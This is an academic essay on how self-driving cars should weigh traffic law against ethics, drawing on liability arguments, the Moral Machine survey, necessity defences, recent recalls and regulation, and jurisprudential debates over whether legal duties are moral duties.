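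In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) argues that firms will have financial reasons for how they design self-driving cars to behave. He draws on Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge who in 1897 recommended looking at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail. Casey argues that profit-maximising firms will similarly design their cars to minimise liability, which is the harm that a court can make them pay for, and will consider other harm only as far as it affects profit.

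In Casey's main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. A self-driving car can either hit them or swerve so sharply that it overturns with its one passenger inside. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the injuries its car causes, whoever was at fault. Under contributory negligence, it pays nothing to victims whose own carelessness helped cause the accident.

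| Liability rule | Cost of hitting the teenagers | Cost of swerving | Cheaper manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Five payouts | One payout | Swerve |
| Contributory negligence | None | One payout | Stay on course |

The moral facts are the same in both rows, but the profitable manoeuvre changes. Casey gives an everyday example, Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car's speed close to the posted limit. Small changes in that speed would alter the risk to many people. Hardly anyone expects Tesla to write an ethical analysis of the correct speed for each road, because people assume that its engineers looked up the limit.

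This is plausible as a prediction about companies, though they worry about more than liability. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's future cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. The press criticized the remarks, and within days the company said he had been misquoted. Casey, who reports the episode, grants that media backlash and consumer psychology can affect a firm's calculation, but treats them as further factors in the same pursuit of profit.

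However, predicting what firms will do does not justify their doing it, and liability is an incomplete guide to design. Courts assess damages after the event, but an engineer has to choose a passing distance before any court has ruled on it. Liability also covers only harm for which somebody can recover damages, so if the car frightens a cyclist without touching her, the firm will usually pay nothing. Where damages include lost earnings, injuring a high earner costs the firm more, so its cheapest policy might be to drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Few people in the poor neighbourhoods would accept that as a justification, and it is hard to reconcile with the German ban on weighing lives by personal traits.

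A more basic problem is that a legislature cannot choose between strict liability and contributory negligence by asking which rule minimises liability, because the rule determines what the liability is. It needs some other reason, such as fairness to the careless teenagers or to the passenger. Casey seems to accept this, concluding that if people find the cars' decisions unethical, they should change the legal incentives democratically, and that citizens are responsible for closing the gap between law and morality.

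So Casey's argument moves the moral reasoning from the manufacturer to the legislature but does not show that it is unnecessary. Premise 3 still stands, because it does not specify who must supply the justification. The argument also supports the need for legal constraints, because if firms do respond mainly to liability, a moral principle with no legal backing will make little difference to how their cars drive.

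### Whether a manufacturer could rely on ethics alone

A manufacturer that sincerely wants to do what is right could ask the public or moral philosophers, but the philosophers disagree. Casey cites a 2009 survey in which 68% of professional philosophers would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, 8% would not, and the rest were in some way undecided.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, surveyed people's preferences about self-driving car crashes on a larger scale than anyone had attempted before. Their website, which opened in June 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes, one if it swerved and one if it stayed on course. Each outcome killed some characters and spared others. A session contained 13 choices. The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness,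 social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed a character's probability of survival, averaged over the other factors. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

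Awad and colleagues found that the 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents fell into three clusters with different preferences. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. A "Southern" cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries and places with French influence, had stronger preferences for the young and for women than the other clusters. Its preference for humans over pets was weaker. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. This difference could matter in Cases A and B, where the pedestrian who steps out may well be breaking the law.

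The disagreement is easy to exaggerate. Nearly half a million respondents gave details such as their age, income and religious views, and none of these characteristics reversed the direction of any preference. The clusters also differ largely in the strength of their preferences. If premise 4 rested on the Moral Machine alone, it might amount to little more than the claim that people weight similar considerations differently.

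The disagreement looks deeper when people can refuse to choose between victims. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simplified versions of the dilemmas to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among those who had to choose whom the car should save, 87.7% chose women over men. When others could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. In a second study, they worded the equal option to say explicitly that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex, fitness and social status, but 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

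Even the preference for saving the greater number may depend on how researchers ask about it. In the book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants in this research still wanted to save more lives when equal treatment was an option. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the figures, so that 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose the larger group. If so, one of the Moral Machine's three strongest results looks much less secure.

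A majority can also prefer something unfair, and better surveys will not change that. In the original experiment, people tended to spare executives over homeless people, but this preference gives a homeless person no reason to accept a greater risk of death. Awad and colleagues note that the preference for sparing children conflicts with the German ethics commission's rule against distinguishing by personal features such as age, but they do not conclude that the commission should defer to the public. They say policymakers should know public opinion, be ready to explain a decision that departs from it, and expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They also describe their sample as self-selected, deny that their data settle what societies prefer, and hope that governments will hold public consultations.

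The dilemmas were also unrealistic, because every character was identified and every death was certain. They are little help in deciding how much room to give a cyclist. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, told Inside Science that driverless cars would rarely face such life-or-death cases but would constantly shift risk from some people to others. People can disagree about those shifts too. In the German survey's situations, a designer who minimises crashes will keep the car in the middle, unlike the average participant.

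### Who may settle the disagreement

Disagreement alone does not create a need for law. People disagree about eating meat, but butchers may act on their own view because customers who disagree can shop elsewhere. A cyclist, however, cannot choose which manufacturer's car overtakes her. She did not buy the car or accept its terms of use, and she may never learn what passing distance its engineers chose.

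In *According to Whose Morals?*, Pődör and Lakatos (2025) discuss the view that software which decides over life and death exercises political power. A legislature's decision is part of the democratic process, but leaving the decision to a company's engineers creates a "democratic deficit". Human drivers are also vulnerable to one another, which gives each of them some reason for restraint. A large company is not vulnerable in this way, and it can lobby for its own interests.

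Pődör and Lakatos argue that modern legal systems do not punish every moral wrong or require every good deed, and that a moral rule written into law can be too rigid. They imagine a law that forbids sacrificing any life, so a car may not swerve and five people die. They expect legislators, who are committed to the equal dignity of persons, to restrict what the software may do but avoid telling it whom to sacrifice. On their account, the European Union's AI Act treats self-driving cars as high-risk systems and requires such things as documentation, transparency and human oversight, but does not specify how a car should resolve a moral dilemma.

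They propose an "integrated model" in which society agrees publicly on principles, engineers build them into the design from the start, and auditors and certification bodies check them. The model integrates institutions more than norms, though, and they admit that it leaves the tension between duties and outcomes unresolved. A manufacturer that adopted all of it would still not know what to do in Case B.

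This makes premises 1 and 5 hard to hold together. If public rules fixed every passing distance, the manufacturer would have nothing left to decide and would need no ethics of its own. If they fix less, as they surely will, cyclists remain exposed to choices they never agreed to. Premise 5 is therefore too strong. A more defensible version would require public rules where the stakes are highest or where a manufacturer has an interest in choosing badly. For the remaining choices it would require public reasons, so a manufacturer would have to disclose and explain its passing distance, and a regulator could object. Public rules can also be unjust, which is another reason ethics is still needed after the legislature has acted.

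With premise 5 weakened, the argument seems valid. The design must take account of both law and ethics, because the law does not settle how to distribute every risk, and no manufacturer has the standing to decide this solely by its own judgment. This does not show that a single framework must contain both. A company's lawyers could tell the engineers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres, and an ethics panel that knew no law could then recommend 2 metres. The two groups would need no common theory, notation or authority. This division of labour works as long as at least one lawful path is also morally acceptable.

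## When law and ethics ask for different manoeuvres

In Case A, the traffic code forbids every path that would miss the pedestrian, so no lawful path seems morally acceptable. But the code is only part of the law, and the other parts remove many such conflicts.

### Conflicts that disappear in the wider law

Sometimes a traffic rule already contains the exception. Under *Leming v. Texas*, the ruling on fallen branches and stray cyclists, a driver who leaves the lane needs no excuse, because the rule requires staying in it only as far as is practical. D'Amato and colleagues think developers can assume that the ruling also covers pedestrians and other fallen objects. That seems reasonable for drifting over an ordinary lane marking, but a solid centre line may come under a separate, stricter provision, so a car that crosses one may still need a defence.

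A driver who pleads necessity admits breaking a rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative, and a judge or jury decides whether that is true. In *People v. Morris*, a 1987 California appeal about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can reasonably expect a citizen to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Some states, including Texas, have put the defence in their criminal code, while in others it comes from court decisions.

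Florida's standard jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues reproduce, set six conditions. Suppose the car in Case A was travelling carefully at 50 km/h and the pedestrian stepped out 12 metres ahead.

1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was an emergency and did not intentionally cause it. Software has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a court would presumably ask whether the sensor data gave good grounds for detecting a person. The pedestrian, not the car, caused the emergency.
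2. The emergency threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else. A car that brakes as hard as it can still hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h, which can cause serious injury.
3. The harm was real and imminent. At 50 km/h, the car covers 12 metres in less than a second.
4. The defendant had no other reasonable way to avoid it. Braking alone is not enough. If the pedestrian had been 20 metres away, braking would have worked and the defence would fail. It would also fail if the car had room to steer around the pedestrian within its lane.
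5. The defendant broke the rule out of necessity, to avoid the emergency. The car crosses the line to get round the pedestrian and then returns. The Waymo that stayed on the wrong side for nearly two blocks in San Francisco would struggle to meet this condition for most of that distance.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. The oncoming lane is empty, so crossing the line hurts nobody.

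The last condition is easy to meet only because the car can detect that the lane is empty. If a bend or a parked lorry hides the oncoming traffic, the car can't determine what harm it might cause, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that the swerve may then count as negligent instead of necessary. With a clear view, the swerve in Case A breaks the traffic code but has a good legal defence, so law and ethics both allow it.

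The hospital journey in *Morris* is harder to transfer to a self-driving car. A driverless taxi may not detect that its passenger is bleeding. If the passenger reports it, the company's remote staff can call an ambulance, and a court might consider that a reasonable alternative to speeding. The defence also developed for people who explain themselves afterwards, but engineers must decide in advance when the car may break a traffic rule. They can build most of the six conditions into the planner as tests, but one causes problems when the car is at fault.

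### Prakken's near-coincidence thesis

Prakken argues that for self-driving cars the legal and ethical requirements "almost completely coincide", because the ethics of traffic has to rest on the same values as traffic law, safety and efficiency. He also thinks the law has room for most ethical reasons to break a rule. In the Netherlands, for example, a driver may speed slightly or safely pass a red light if necessary to get a wounded person to hospital in time, because a general principle permits breaking a criminal provision to protect a legitimate interest.

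Where no statute contains an exception, courts can rely on unwritten principles. Prakken gives the example of a well-known American case in which a man killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The court refused the claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

Even when law and ethics share the same values, they can reach different verdicts. A legislature writes a rule for thousands of situations, and in some of them following the rule slows everyone down without making anyone safer. Safety and efficiency can also conflict, as Prakken acknowledges. They don't cover fairness either, since a car could keep traffic safe and efficient overall while putting most of the remaining risk on cyclists.

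Prakken's own examples also make the thesis harder to defend. He considers it illegal but socially acceptable to pass a stationary vehicle, as in Case C, or to go slightly over the speed limit in a queue where everyone does. He concludes that legal rules should guide a self-driving car's behaviour but not be the only thing that determines it.

These examples are compatible with the thesis if "acceptable" means only that breaking the rule does no harm. A driver who waits behind the van does nothing wrong either, so obeying the law would still always be morally permissible. That is plausible if the wait is one minute, but less so if the van stays all afternoon and a full bus is stuck behind the car. The thesis is therefore more convincing as a claim about how often law and ethics agree than as a reason to stop looking for exceptions.

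### Conflicts that remain

The necessity defence does not apply in Case C, because the van threatens nobody. D'Amato and colleagues find no clear legal defence for breaking an unambiguous traffic rule when no one is in danger. Passing the van would save time for the passengers and everyone behind them. Unless people have a moral duty to obey even a pointless rule, the time saved favours crossing the line, so law and ethics conflict, though usually little is at stake. If an ambulance joins the queue, much more is at stake, but then somebody is in danger and the necessity defence may apply.

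The necessity defence can also fail when the car has caused its own emergency. If a car is doing 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, it needs about 27 metres to stop, when at 50 km/h it would have needed about 14. It will hit the pedestrian at roughly 36 km/h unless it crosses the line. Florida's wording excludes only emergencies that the defendant caused intentionally, so a merely careless driver might keep the defence there. D'Amato and colleagues read the requirement more broadly and accept that a vehicle at fault for the situation may be unable to claim necessity, but they still want it to avoid the person.

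It seems right that a car should swerve to avoid a pedestrian even if its own speeding caused the danger, so engineers should not copy the legal test for crossing the centre line into the software unchanged. A planner that checked every condition of that test, including whether the car had caused the danger, would not swerve if the car had been speeding. The pedestrian would then suffer for the car's earlier mistake. A court can consider the whole episode and punish the speeding, but the planner can affect only the next few seconds. Even the law does not entirely favour staying in the lane, because a driver still has a duty of care after making a mistake.

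Case B is different because avoiding one person endangers another. In German criminal law, the rules for such situations depend on who is responsible for the danger. Defensive necessity allows people to turn a danger back on someone who helped to cause it, even by carelessness, unless the interest they protect is much less important than the one they harm. Shifting a danger to someone who had nothing to do with it is called aggressive necessity, and section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies it only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the interest sacrificed.

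In law, one life does not substantially outweigh another. On the prevailing view, ten lives do not outweigh one either, because the law protects each person's rights rather than maximising the number of lives saved. So if ten people run carelessly into the road and the car can avoid them only by killing a cyclist, it is not allowed to swerve.

In Case B, the people in the oncoming car did nothing to create the danger, so if a collision with them could be fatal, the self-driving car must brake in its lane, even though it may kill the pedestrian. The answer would be the same if someone had pushed the pedestrian into the road. The pedestrian would be blameless, but the danger would already threaten them, and only an interest much weightier than one life would justify passing it on to uninvolved people.

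The severity of the second collision matters, however. If the oncoming vehicle is an empty driverless taxi and a collision would only damage it, the pedestrian's life substantially outweighs the damage, and the swerve is justified. The doctrine is more permissive here than the principles of D'Amato and colleagues, who count any collision as harm, whatever its severity.

Whether law and ethics conflict in Case B depends on which ethical view one holds. People who think that nobody may be used to reduce the total harm will agree with the criminal law. Consequentialists will disagree whenever the numbers are unequal, since they would have the car hit one person to spare ten. For them, the conflict is serious, and no legal defence removes it.

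Sometimes the law leaves the choice open. In the 1970s, the German jurist Harro Otto described a driver who can either brake suddenly, killing a motorcyclist who is following too closely, or keep going and kill a careless pedestrian. Both the motorcyclist and the pedestrian have contributed to the danger, and neither has a better claim to be saved. On one analysis, the driver acts lawfully either way, and a self-driving car should choose at random. Choosing at random would stop programmers from favouring one kind of victim, but two identical cars in identical situations could then kill different people, and the manufacturer would find it hard to explain this to the victims' families.

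Lawful driving can still be careless of others, as when a car passes a cyclist at a legal but intimidating distance. This is a moral failing, but it does not create a conflict between law and ethics, because the law permits the better behaviour without requiring it.

### How people judge the minor conflicts

Experts who work on self-driving cars seem fairly relaxed about the cars breaking minor rules. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these experts, 12 from academia and six from industry. They recruited them through their own networks and referrals. The experts' fields included motion planning, safety, ethics, psychology and law.

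The experts first explained what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They then watched a video of a self-driving car catching up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. The car could not legally cross the solid double yellow lines, and no safe passing zone was in sight, but the opposite lane was empty for the moment. The passenger had an important meeting to get to. The experts said what they thought would happen next and why, and the researchers sorted their reasons into 13 categories, such as safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance with regulations.

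Many answers were predictions, but some experts also said what the car *should* do. Only one, the sole specialist in the legal aspects of self-driving cars, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several others wanted it to overtake, arguing that a slow car disrupts traffic, frustrates its passengers and raises emissions, and that a car close behind can make a cyclist nervous. Nearly everyone put safety first. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated legal compliance as "conditional", meaning that they valued it but often set it aside when it conflicted with other goals.

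On this basis they propose that a car should always put safety first and obey the law by default. It could depart from the law, within limits, when strict compliance would obstruct values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as it fully maintains safety.

The study is weaker evidence about what cars should do than this proposal suggests. The experts were asked to predict behaviour, and gave moral opinions only when they chose to. The paper also cites the same expert as supporting both overtaking and strict rule-following. Some of the disagreement was about the law, because one expert believed that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. If that expert is right, the conflict does not arise in Britain. Others expected a human driver to take over and pass the cyclist, which cannot happen in a car without a human driver.

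Overtaking a cyclist is also riskier than going round the van in Case C. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and has to gain 30 metres on whatever it passes. Passing a stationary van takes about 2.2 seconds, while passing a cyclist at 25 km/h takes about 4.3 seconds. In that time the car and any oncoming car at the same speed each cover 60 metres, so overtaking the cyclist requires about 120 metres of clear road, compared with 60 for the van. An opposite lane that is "currently empty" may not stay empty for long enough, which is presumably one reason the road has double yellow lines.

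Safety is a stronger reason to break traffic rules than convenience. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that self-driving cars should be able to break traffic rules when this lowers the overall risk of harm. They examined two kinds of breach, speeding and driving onto the pavement. They consulted experts informally and drew on published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, an official body that reviews the law. The consultation's 178 respondents included vehicle manufacturers, police forces, law firms and private individuals.

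Respondents disagreed about speeding. Some thought a car should never exceed the limit, because any tolerance would become the new limit and because the car should not have started a manoeuvre that requires speeding. Others would allow speeding for at most five or ten seconds, to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives. None wanted cars to go far above the limit.

Most respondents accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. These three purposes differ legally. Reed and colleagues quote a British statute on driving off the road that provides a defence for saving life, putting out a fire or meeting a similar emergency. This defence could probably cover mounting the kerb to avoid hitting someone, so law and ethics agree in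 that case. It is less certain to cover making room for an ambulance, because Britain's Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb for that purpose. Mounting the kerb to ease a traffic jam has no such defence and resembles Case C.

Because nobody can list every situation in advance, Reed and colleagues want governments to define "ethical goal functions". These are mathematical statements of how good or bad different kinds of behaviour are, which the car would use to compare obeying a rule with breaking it. They propose several safeguards:

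- Legislators, not manufacturers, set the function, after consulting the public.
- Developers test its effects in simulation before it becomes law.
- Governments review it as evidence comes in from real roads.
- Owners and passengers cannot change it.

Each country could have its own function, and a car would switch functions when it crossed a border. After a collision, the manufacturer could use the function to show why the car acted as it did.

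The safeguards address the worry that companies would excuse themselves from inconvenient rules. They also change what counts as breaking the law. If a legislature enacts a function that requires the car to exceed the speed limit in some situation, the car follows one law by breaking another, and the legislature still has to say which prevails. Once it does, law and ethics conflict only if the function itself is wrong.

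Other road users also have to anticipate what the car will do. If they expect it to stop at a red light and it doesn't, its calculation that going through is safer may be wrong. Unusual caution can be just as surprising. Reed and colleagues cite a study by Noah Goodall in which self-driving cars were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. He suggests that where and when they stopped at junctions contributed to this.

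### What has happened on real roads

In February 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, as many human drivers do. The feature worked only if the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. One purpose of a full stop is to give drivers time to notice someone they have missed, and a car that skips the stop because it has detected nobody is relying on the same detection that the stop is supposed to back up. Tesla could have argued that stopping for nobody serves no purpose, as in Case C, but for this reason the comparison is not very good. The only benefit of rolling through was saving a second or two, so the ethical case for breaking the rule was weak, and the law and ethics probably both favoured stopping.

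In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after some of its cars drove past stopped school buses. American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. No competing duty required the cars to keep going, and driving past the buses was wrong both legally and ethically.

Most of the incidents involving emergency services belong in this category. In a letter to driverless car developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency and said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases".

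DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, reports that as many as five Waymos blocked police and emergency crews heading to a shooting in Austin. According to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, journalists found at least six incidents up to March in which responders had to take control of a Waymo. In its letter, NHTSA points out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but it names no penalty for companies that fail to fix the problem.

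The cases in the letter look mostly like failures of perception and response, which are wrong under both law and ethics. A better theory of conflicting duties would not have helped a car that failed to recognise smoke or a flare. A real conflict could arise if a car noticed an ambulance behind it and could make room only by mounting the kerb or crossing a solid line, though the necessity defence might well cover that breach.

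Until recently, Californian police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains that new state rules make the manufacturer answerable. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who observes an alleged violation may issue the manufacturer a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and that local officials can electronically order cars out of an emergency zone.

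A notice does not establish whether the car was right to break the rule. An officer may see a car cross a solid line without seeing the pedestrian it avoided. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the DMV as saying it will investigate each notice and determine "what remediation, if any, is required". If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The words "if any" seem to let a company show that the crossing was necessary.

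The investigation matters more than it would for a human driver. A court that wrongly convicts one driver of crossing the line in Case A is unjust to that driver. If the DMV made the same mistake and the company responded by forbidding its software to cross solid lines, every car in the fleet would stay in its lane when a pedestrian stepped out.

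## Whether law and morality are one set of duties or two

In Case C, the traffic code requires the car to wait behind the van, although going round it would harm nobody. Calling this a conflict between law and ethics assumes that legal duties and moral duties are different, and philosophers of law disagree about whether they are. On the two-system view, law and morality are separate sets of norms, so a legal duty can have no moral force. On the one-system view, a legal duty is a moral duty that exists because of what legislatures, courts and similar institutions have done.

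Both sides accept that laws can change what people morally ought to do. Watson calls this uncontroversial in *In What Sense Is Law a Moral Practice?*, a review of a book that defends the one-system view. For example, once a country has adopted driving on the right, driving on the left there is dangerous and therefore wrong. The two sides disagree about whether the legal duty to keep right is separate from the moral one. A car has no duties of either sort, so these duties belong to a human driver or to the company that programs the car.

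### Law as social fact

H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz are the best-known modern defenders of the two-system view. Both were legal positivists, who think that what the law is depends ultimately on social facts, such as what people have enacted and what judges accept, and not on whether the law is good.

Hershovitz (2015), in *The End of Jurisprudence*, rejects this view but illustrates it with a 35 mph sign near his house. On this view, a driver there has a legal duty to stay under 35 because an agency set the limit, a statute authorised the agency, and the state constitution authorised the legislature that passed the statute. For Hart, the constitution counts because of the "rule of recognition", a practice among judges and other officials of using shared criteria to identify the law. This practice exists because officials follow it and think they should, not because a higher rule makes it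 valid.

The positivist argument runs as follows.

1. What the law is in a given place depends on social facts about its institutions and officials.
2. Those facts can make a rule law even if nobody has a moral reason to follow it.
3. A rule of law that requires something imposes a legal duty to do it.
4. Therefore somebody can have a legal duty without a moral duty to do the same thing.

This fits Case C well. The legislature banned crossing the line and the courts enforce the ban, so there is a legal duty to wait even if waiting is pointless.

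Premise 1 covers only what people do and accept, and the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what anyone ought to do follows from facts alone, so it is unclear why such a duty should guide anyone. Many positivists reply that a statement of legal duty is descriptive: it describes what people would be morally bound to do if the law had the moral authority that officials claim for it. Hershovitz compares this to reporting what your grandmother thinks you ought to do, which can be accurate even if she is wrong. Greenberg (2016), in *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law*, calls such duties "paper" obligations. A sociologist can report that Judaism forbids eating meat with milk without taking a position on whether Jews should avoid it.

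The reply answers Hume, but it implies that a legal duty does not by itself give anyone a moral reason to act. Positivists therefore need a separate account of when people have a moral reason to do what the law requires, and Raz's is the most influential.

### Exclusionary reasons and legitimate authority

Raz compared authorities to arbitrators. Suppose two drivers cannot agree who should pay for a dent and ask a third person to decide. She hears both sides and tells one driver to pay half. Her decision is supposed to replace his arguments. If he weighs it against them instead, he counts them twice, because she has already considered them, and there was no point in asking her.

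As Craig explains in *Raz and His Critics*, an authoritative directive therefore gives people both an ordinary reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz called the combination a "protected reason". The exclusion has a limited scope. For example, a solid centre line might exclude delay, which the highway engineers took into account when they painted it, but not danger to a pedestrian.

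No single weight can represent a line of that kind. Suppose a long queue behind the van gives a driver 100 units of reason to cross, and a slight risk of injuring a pedestrian gives 10. The line gives 2 units of ordinary reason not to cross, and it also excludes delay as a reason to cross. The driver may not cross to spare the queue, because its 100 units do not count, but may cross to protect the pedestrian, because 10 exceeds 2. If the line instead had one larger weight and no exclusion, that weight would have to be more than 100 to keep the driver in the lane despite the queue and less than 10 to let the driver cross for the pedestrian, which is impossible. A programmer could get the right results by setting the cost of delay to zero near solid lines, but that would exclude delay rather than outweigh it.

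Critics doubt that real laws work this way. According to *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons*, examples of exclusion in a strong sense are extremely hard to find, and exclusion in any weaker sense looks the same as weight. Himma argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that sound deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. If somebody abandoned the van for a week, most people would presumably cross the line, which suggests that a long enough delay does count. Raz could fairly answer that the line excludes only ordinary delays, but if every extreme case needs its own limit on the exclusion, a very heavy weight starts to look like the simpler explanation. The arithmetic shows that exclusion and weight are different patterns of reasoning, but not which one traffic law follows.

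A directive excludes other reasons only if its source has legitimate authority. A source passes Raz's test, the "normal justification thesis", if people would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating its directives as binding than by judging each case for themselves. A driver approaching a blind crest cannot see what is coming, but the engineers have surveyed the road. She will avoid more head-on collisions by obeying the line than by trusting her own judgment, so the line has authority over her there. People must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani describes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

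The test can have different results for different people. Raz thought that an expert on drugs might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even though her neighbours are. Similarly, a manufacturer whose self-driving car measures gaps more accurately than any human might have less reason to defer to a centre line. But the manufacturer may not know the road's crash history, and other drivers will still expect its cars to stay in their lane.

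Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the test supplies reasons of the wrong kind. A passenger may drive much better than the person at the wheel, who would do well to take her advice, but this doesn't give her a right to issue orders. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test also fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. People may owe some respect to a speed limit their elected council chose, even if an unelected engineer would have chosen a better one. Raz's defenders could count respect for fair procedures among the reasons that already apply to people, but they would then need a theory of democracy that the test does not provide.

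### Law as part of morality

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most prominent critic, pointed out that judges who agree on all the social facts can still disagree about what the law is. One judge might go by the words of a statute and another by what the legislature intended. Dworkin thought positivists could not explain such disagreements, though they dispute this. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he proposed replacing the picture of law and morality as two systems. He defined legal rights as political rights that people can properly enforce through courts on demand, "without need for further legislation" (quoted in Dyzenhaus, *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, 2022).

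Dworkin argued for the one-system view partly by claiming that the two-system view is circular. If law and morality were separate systems, he argued, the question of how they are related would have to be either legal or moral, and either way the answer would assume what it was meant to prove. Greenberg, who also holds the one-system view, finds this argument extremely weak. The question is not about what law or morality requires, so he sees no reason to expect legal or moral norms to answer it.

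Hershovitz has a better argument, which starts from practices that resemble law. One of his examples is a list of rules on the wall of a rented beach house. The rule against smoking probably gives guests a moral duty, because the owner has a say in what happens to her house. The rule "Have fun!" gives them no duty at all. A rule that guests must take out the rubbish when they leave probably obliges them to do it by the time they leave, since the owner has no interest in the exact moment. Nobody needs to suppose that there are also special "rental house" duties, separate from morality and self-interest. His argument can be set out in premises:

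1. People who make promises or post house rules change what others morally owe them, or what they owe others, by changing facts that matter morally.
2. They do not create a new kind of duty in addition to moral and prudential ones.
3. Making law is a practice of the same general sort.
4. The ways people talk about legal duties make sense without a separate kind of duty.
5. Therefore there is no good reason to believe in distinctively legal duties. Those that exist are moral duties that arise from legal practice.

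Hershovitz admits this is not a proof. Someone could reject premise 3 because law is a large, organised system. But the official rules of chess are too, and Hershovitz thinks a player in a casual game has no duty to follow all of them. Premise 4 is more vulnerable, because people talk about legal duties to do terrible things.

Greenberg (2014), in *The Moral Impact Theory of Law*, argues that legal duties are the moral duties that legal institutions create "in the legally proper way". He needs this restriction because institutions also create moral duties that nobody would call legal. For example, a government that persecutes a minority gives people a moral duty to protect its victims. Greenberg argues that this duty has not arisen in the proper way, because law is supposed to improve the moral situation and this is a duty to undo the damage. Schaus (2015), in *How To Think About Law as Morality*,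 raises a more ordinary problem. Lower speed limits may give people a moral duty to leave earlier for appointments, which isn't a legal duty either. Schaus suggests that legal duties are instead those that legal institutions have the moral standing to hold people to. The police may stop someone for speeding, for example, but not for being late to an appointment.

Greenberg's theory also changes how to interpret a statute. In *Smith v. United States*, a man had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the law imposed a longer sentence on anyone who "uses a firearm" in a drug crime. The words cover a trade, but Congress probably had in mind using a gun as a weapon. Greenberg would settle the case by asking how the enactment changed people's moral obligations, taking into account considerations such as democracy and fairness.

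This view could remove the conflict in Case C. Greenberg imagines a statute that clearly describes one scheme, while most people misunderstand it and follow a slightly different one. He thinks the legal duty may be to follow the scheme that people actually use. Similarly, if the code bans every crossing of a solid line, but all the drivers in a city go round stopped vans and expect others to do the same, the real legal duty might already contain an exception. Respect for the legislature's decision, however, counts in favour of the text. On Hart's view, the answer depends on how judges treat such a practice. Watson, in *In Defense of the Standard Picture*, accepts that a traffic regulation can create a moral duty by coordinating expectations, but identifies the law with what the text communicates. If Greenberg is right, engineers cannot compile a database of legal duties from the traffic code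 without making moral judgments.

### Unjust laws and justified breaches

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required U.S. marshals to help capture people accused of escaping slavery. No marshal could have had a moral duty to do that. If legal duties are moral duties, no marshal had a legal duty to do it either, which seems false. *There Are No Easy Counterexamples to Legal Anti-Positivism* discusses a starker case, a community that sincerely accepts and enforces a rule demanding a human sacrifice every New Year's Eve. On the one-system view, everybody there could be mistaken about whether the rule is law.

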